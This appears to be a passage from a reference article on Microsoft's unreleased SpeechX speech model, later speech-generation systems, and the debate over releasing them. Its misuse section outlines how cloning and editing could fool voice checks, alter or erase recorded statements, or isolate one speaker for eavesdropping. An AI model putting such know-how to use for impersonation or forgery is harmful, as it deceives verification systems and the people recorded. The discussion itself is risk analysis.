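### Later models and the move to continuous representations

Later work has kept SpeechX's goal of one model for many speech tasks but changed the design. In *Metis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues call SpeechX and UniAudio pioneering works, but object that both need large amounts of paired training data for each task and are slow because they generate tokens one by one. Their model first learns from 300,000 hours of speech without task labels, then adapts to each task. It fills in masked tokens in parallel over several rounds. The paper gives no scores for SpeechX. In speaker extraction, it reports word error rates of 20.08% for UniAudio, 6.31% for Metis and 6.19% for an expert model.

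Some models still use discrete tokens. *UniSE* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a single language model that restores speech, extracts a speaker and separates voices. *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026) describes a model with a backbone similar to VALL-E's. But several other teams have dropped the codebook and use a continuous representation, which keeps each frame as a vector of ordinary numbers instead of rounding it to listed entries.

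This creates a difficulty for a language model. It can assign a probability to each of 1,024 codes, but it cannot list every possible vector. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization*, solved this in MELLE, a text-to-speech model whose developers include three of SpeechX's authors. At each step *t*, the network predicts a mean *μ<sub>t</sub>* and a spread *σ<sub>t</sub>*, and the model draws a vector

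*z<sub>t</sub>* = *μ<sub>t</sub>* + *σ<sub>t</sub>* ⊙ *ε*

where *ε* is random noise from a standard normal distribution and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A further network turns *z<sub>t</sub>* into a frame of a mel spectrogram. MELLE thus returns to the representation that VALL-E had abandoned, but it keeps VALL-E's step-by-step generation and random variation. An extra term in its training loss discourages frames that barely change, because codec language models can get stuck in silence or persistent noise. MELLE also needs no second network for the finer layers. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 1.47% when it continued a recording, about half of VALL-E's and slightly below the 1.61% for real speech.

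FELLE, a related model cited in *SemaVoice* (2026), builds each frame from coarse to fine by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a realistic output in small steps. Microsoft's VibeVoice uses a similar process called diffusion. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tokenizers, one for sound and one for content, that each produce 7.5 frames a second. EnCodec produces 75 frames a second, with eight tokens in each. Ninety minutes of speech therefore come to 40,500 frames in VibeVoice, compared with 3.24 million tokens in EnCodec. This makes the sequence much shorter, but each VibeVoice frame is a vector, so the stored data may not be smaller.

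The shorter sequence comes with lower intelligibility. On a set of clean recordings, VibeVoice's sound tokenizer scored 0.83 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, while EnCodec with eight codebooks scored 0.94. VibeVoice did better on PESQ, scoring 3.07 to EnCodec's 2.72. Unlike SpeechX, VibeVoice only generates speech and does not handle background noise.

The closest recent counterpart to SpeechX is AuK, which *AuK Technical Report* (2026) introduces. It generates and edits speech, removes noise and separates voices, all from written instructions. It represents each second of sound as 50 vectors of 64 numbers, and speech encoded and decoded this way scores 4.14 on PESQ. That is far above EnCodec's 2.69, though on different recordings. AuK learns by flow matching. During training, the system mixes a real recording's vectors *z*<sub>1</sub> with random noise *z*<sub>0</sub>:

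*z<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *t*)*z*<sub>0</sub> + *t z*<sub>1</sub>, for *t* between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict the direction *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>0</sub>, which leads from noise to speech. To produce new audio, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions for 32 steps. It generates the whole recording at once, so the system has to set the length in advance. For an edit, the system multiplies the original duration by the ratio of the new text's length to the old text's. SpeechX's format for noisy recordings had no such rule.

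AuK uses some of the same methods as SpeechX. It is trained on generation alone before other tasks are added, and it can clone a voice without a transcript of the enrollment clip. AuK had a word error rate of 9.12% when separating two voices, compared with 9.34% for a specialised model. Its training material represents 1.95 million hours of audio, so the change of representation is only one possible reason for its results. Editing is still difficult. On one benchmark of varied spoken edits, AuK met every requirement in 12.44% of cases, and a faster version in 13.85%.

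Newer systems also use text in ways that avoid the transcript problem. *Textraction* (Eisenberg, Gannot and Chazan, 2026) lets the user describe which sounds to keep or remove, such as a loud man's voice or a barking dog. The description identifies the speaker without giving the model any of the words it has to recover.

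## Misuse risks and why SpeechX was not released

Microsoft never released SpeechX and has not explained why. On the project page, it lists two ways to misuse the model and two safeguards that real-world use would need, but it does not mention a decision about release. It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft withheld SpeechX because of the risk of misuse, but the evidence is weaker than for Voicebox, which Meta said it withheld for that reason.

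### What Microsoft published

Microsoft put the project page online on 13 August 2023, the day before the paper appeared, and last edited it two weeks later. The page links to the paper and has four audio samples each for text-to-speech, clean editing, background-preserving editing, noise suppression and speaker extraction, and some for speech removal. Microsoft says it provides the samples "for the sole purpose of illustrating SpeechX". It offers no code, online service or weights, the trained values needed to run the network.

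Xiaofei Wang and colleagues link in their footnotes to public copies of many of the tools they used, including the phoneme converter, the speech recognizer and two of the expert models. They link only to samples for SpeechX itself. In January 2025, Microsoft slides for a speech technology panel still pointed only to the paper and the project page.

The paper has no ethics section and does not discuss releasing the model. Its conclusion proposes more tasks, more stable generation, a better codec and finer control over the voice, but no safeguards.

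### The ethics statement

The only discussion of misuse is a single paragraph at the foot of the project page. Microsoft first lists possible uses, among them education, journalism, translation and accessibility. It then names two risks, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". For use in the real world with speakers the model has not met, it sets two conditions:

- a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voice
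- a model that detects synthetic speech

Microsoft also says it ran the experiments assuming that the user agrees to be the target speaker. The target speakers in the published tests were audiobook readers from LibriSpeech, and the paper does not mention asking for their consent.

Microsoft used almost the same wording as this paragraph, with the name changed, on its *VALL-E Family* pages for VALL-E 2, its 2024 text-to-speech model, and for a sibling model, VALL-E R. This explains why the SpeechX version deals with speech synthesis but does not mention editing, speaker extraction or speech removal, the abilities that set SpeechX apart from VALL-E.

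On both VALL-E pages, but not on the SpeechX page, Microsoft states that it currently has "no plans" to put the model into a product or widen public access. It does not give misuse as the reason on either page. The VALL-E 2 page mentions the plans and the risks in the same paragraph, however, and readers have inferred that one explains the other. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it*, for example, said that VALL-E 2 would remain a research project because of the risk of misuse.

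Microsoft published no statement about its plans for SpeechX, so any link between misuse concerns and the decision not to release it is an inference. Microsoft did name serious risks and set conditions for real-world use, and it never announced that SpeechX had met them. But there are ordinary explanations too. Research groups often publish a paper without the model. SpeechX also had clear technical limits, including the codec's loss of sound quality and poor noise suppression without a transcript. And Microsoft sells speech services, so it had a commercial reason to keep its methods for its own products. Concern about misuse probably played some part, but nothing on the record shows that it was the deciding reason.

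### Which abilities create which risks

Most of the tasks have an obvious harmless use but can also be used for harm without changing the model. The middle column of the table below lists uses that Microsoft suggests on the project page, and the right-hand column lists harmful uses inferred from what each task does.

| Ability | Intended use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot text-to-speech | Education, translation, accessibility | Passing a voice check, or impersonating someone on a call |
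| Both kinds of editing | Correcting misspoken words | Changing what a person appears to have said |
| Target speaker extraction | Picking one voice out of a mixture | Listening in on one person in a crowded room |
| Speech removal | Redacting audio | Erasing a statement from a recording used as evidence |
| Noise suppression | Cleaning up a recording | Removing sounds that show where someone made it |

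Voice cloning is the best known of these risks, but editing may be harder to guard against. An edited recording can keep the real occasion, the speaker and most of the words, whereas a cloned message has to be plausible from start to finish. In one of Microsoft's own noisy samples, the original speaker describes something as "hardly to be thought of as likely to arouse opposition". In the edited version, it is "always expected to provoke strong opposition". This small edit reverses the meaning and is meant to leave the voice and background unchanged.

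A sudden change in background noise is one clue that a recording has been spliced, and SpeechX's background-preserving editing is designed to avoid such a change. SpeechX was unreliable for forgery because it got about one word in seven wrong when editing noisy speech, but a forger could generate several versions and keep the best.

### Spoofing and detection, both untested

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues did not test whether SpeechX could fool a voice check, but they came close. Such a check typically turns two recordings into numerical profiles, *a* and *b*, and accepts the caller if

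cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold chosen by the operator. The left-hand side is the speaker similarity (SIM) that the team reported, and they computed it with TitaNet-Large, a network built for speaker verification. What they left out was the threshold. A spoofing test would count how many synthetic clips score above *τ*, and set *τ* so that few real strangers get through.

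The average similarity does not show how many clips would pass the threshold *τ*. If *τ* is 0.7 and every clip scores 0.58, the average for SpeechX, none pass. If half score 0.80 and half score 0.36, the average is still 0.58, but half pass. The paper gives only the average. A real system may also look for signs of synthetic speech, which SIM does not measure.

The team also did not test a detector, although Microsoft made one a condition of real-world use. The Voicebox team trained a classifier to tell its model's output from real speech. This would have been difficult for SpeechX, because even the words that the user leaves alone come out of EnCodec's decoder. A detector that picks up traces of the codec might therefore flag both a forged sentence and an honest recording from which someone had removed traffic noise. It would also have trouble locating an edit, because the traces run through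 the entire file. Finding the changed words requires another clue, such as a mismatch in rhythm, or a copy of the original.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare the fakes are. If a bank received 100,000 calls, 100 of them using a synthetic voice, a detector that caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real callers would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The bank could use the alarms to decide which callers need a second check, but not as proof of fraud.

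Outside researchers cannot fill these gaps with the published material. The project page has only eight edited recordings, too few to train a detector or measure its errors. Microsoft also adjusted their volume and resampled them to 16,000 samples a second, which removes all sound above 8,000 hertz. The codec works at 24,000 samples a second and can carry sound up to 12,000 hertz, so the recordings lack any clues between 8,000 and 12,000 hertz.

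### Should such a model stay private?

When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, two months before SpeechX, it kept the model and code private, citing the potential for misuse. The argument applies at least as well to SpeechX, which can alter noisy recordings in ways that Voicebox cannot. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot check who uses the model, ask for the speaker's consent or withdraw access later.

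In 2025, Microsoft released and then withdrew the code for VibeVoice-TTS, a model that generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. According to the news log of its public code repository, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft open-sourced the model on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Misuse came quickly, but Microsoft did not describe the cases or say how many there were, so the extent of the harm is unclear. The repository's front page still listed a download link for the model's weights in 2026, and Microsoft has no way to recall copies that people had already made.

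The main objection to withholding SpeechX is that Microsoft had already published most of what someone would need to rebuild it. The paper describes the prompt formats, loss functions, network sizes and training schedule. EnCodec, LibriLight and the noise collection are public. Anyone with enough computing power and skill could train a similar model.

That requirement still excludes many people. Rebuilding SpeechX means transcribing and processing 60,000 hours of audio and training two networks for 800,000 steps, whereas running a published model takes a download and a suitable computer. Withholding the weights therefore does little to stop a well-funded laboratory but more to stop a casual fraudster, at least until someone else releases an equivalent model.

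Comparable models followed, including UniAudio and VoiceCraft, which could clone voices and edit speech, so keeping SpeechX private can have done little to limit voice cloning. But neither model matched all of SpeechX's abilities, and VoiceCraft's edits sounded much less natural in noisy recordings than in clean ones. Withholding SpeechX may therefore have delayed easy access to editing that preserves background sound, though no one has measured this.

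A PC Gamer writer wondered whether Microsoft's caution about VALL-E 2 was a "clever marketing ruse", since calling a product too dangerous to release draws attention to it. That suspicion fits SpeechX poorly, because Microsoft never advertised it as too dangerous to release. The writer also asked why a company would build a tool whose dangers were obvious from the start. SpeechX can also remove noise and read text aloud, and Microsoft suggests that VALL-E R might help create speech for people with aphasia, a language disorder. Finally, the writer doubted that anyone could keep such technology contained, and Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice supports that doubt.

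Withholding a model also makes it harder to build detectors for its output, because researchers need large numbers of samples to do so. A company could supply these without publishing the weights, by releasing a large set of labelled output or by letting approved researchers use the model. Microsoft announced neither on the SpeechX page.

### Voice cloning as a controlled service

Microsoft began selling voice cloning while SpeechX existed only as a paper. The company already had a precedent for controlling access in Custom Neural Voice, an Azure service for building synthetic voices. Microsoft's undated post *Are you talking to me?* lists three protections for that service: contracts that require the voice actor's consent, access for approved customers only, and a check that the voice in the audio files belongs to the right person.

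In November 2023, three months after the SpeechX page appeared, Microsoft introduced personal voice, a feature that clones a voice from a short sample. Microsoft limited it to approved customers and listed uses. It also added a hidden watermark to the output that identifies the speech as synthetic and shows which voice the customer used, and it let eligible customers test audio for the watermark.

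According to Microsoft's instructions to customers, the speaker must consent by recording a statement that acknowledges the customer will create and use a synthetic version of their voice. The service then compares this statement with the voice sample to confirm that both come from the same person. This makes it harder to clone someone's voice from a clip found online, but the check is only as strong as its resistance to synthetic speech made with another tool.

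Microsoft opened personal voice to general use in May 2024. In July 2025, it moved the feature to a more natural-sounding model (Li, 2025, *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*). It could speak more than 100 languages from a few seconds of audio, and Neowin warned in *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* that the more natural sound increased the risk of malicious use. Microsoft has responded to better cloning by keeping access restricted. Cloning with MAI Voice 1 requires approved access and recorded consent, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*, and the model's successor has the same rules.

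That successor, MAI-Voice-2, came out on 2 June 2026. It clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio and speaks 15 languages. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a test across 11 languages with 2,222 responses, in which 45.5% preferred the synthetic speech, 44% preferred real recordings and 10.5% had no preference. If listeners can't reliably hear a difference, protection against impersonation has to depend more on controls on access than on listeners.

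To clone a voice, a customer must apply for access, wait for approval and then upload the speaker's consent statement with the sample, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft AI says in the launch post that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", but it does not support this with results from any attempt to get around the checks. The company can apply the checks to every customer because the model runs on Microsoft's servers, whereas nobody could enforce them on a downloaded copy of VibeVoice.

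Microsoft released MAI-Voice-2.1, which supports 23 languages, on 1 October 2026. Li Dan's *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the model also clones voices from a few seconds of audio and has consent safeguards.

These services meet the first of the two conditions from 2023, the speaker's approval, more fully than the second, a detector of synthetic speech. Personal voice launched with watermark detection, but this recognises only speech that carries Microsoft's watermark, so it cannot identify the output of another company's model. Microsoft AI mentions neither a watermark nor a detector in the two MAI-Voice-2 documents. The watermark may still apply, because customers reach the cloning feature through the personal voice system.

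The consent rules are also designed for cloning. They apply to a voice profile, which the customer creates once and then uses for new speech. A SpeechX edit needs no profile because the recording supplies the voice. To control such a tool, a company would have to identify the speaker in each recording and check whether that person agrees to the specific change.

Microsoft's newest speech models are for conversation. At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, the company announced MAI Realtime 1 (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026), which it describes as a model for "natural speech-to-speech conversations" (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). The next day, it announced a preview of Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, a cheaper model for automated phone calls such as customer support and appointment booking (Microsoft,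 2026).
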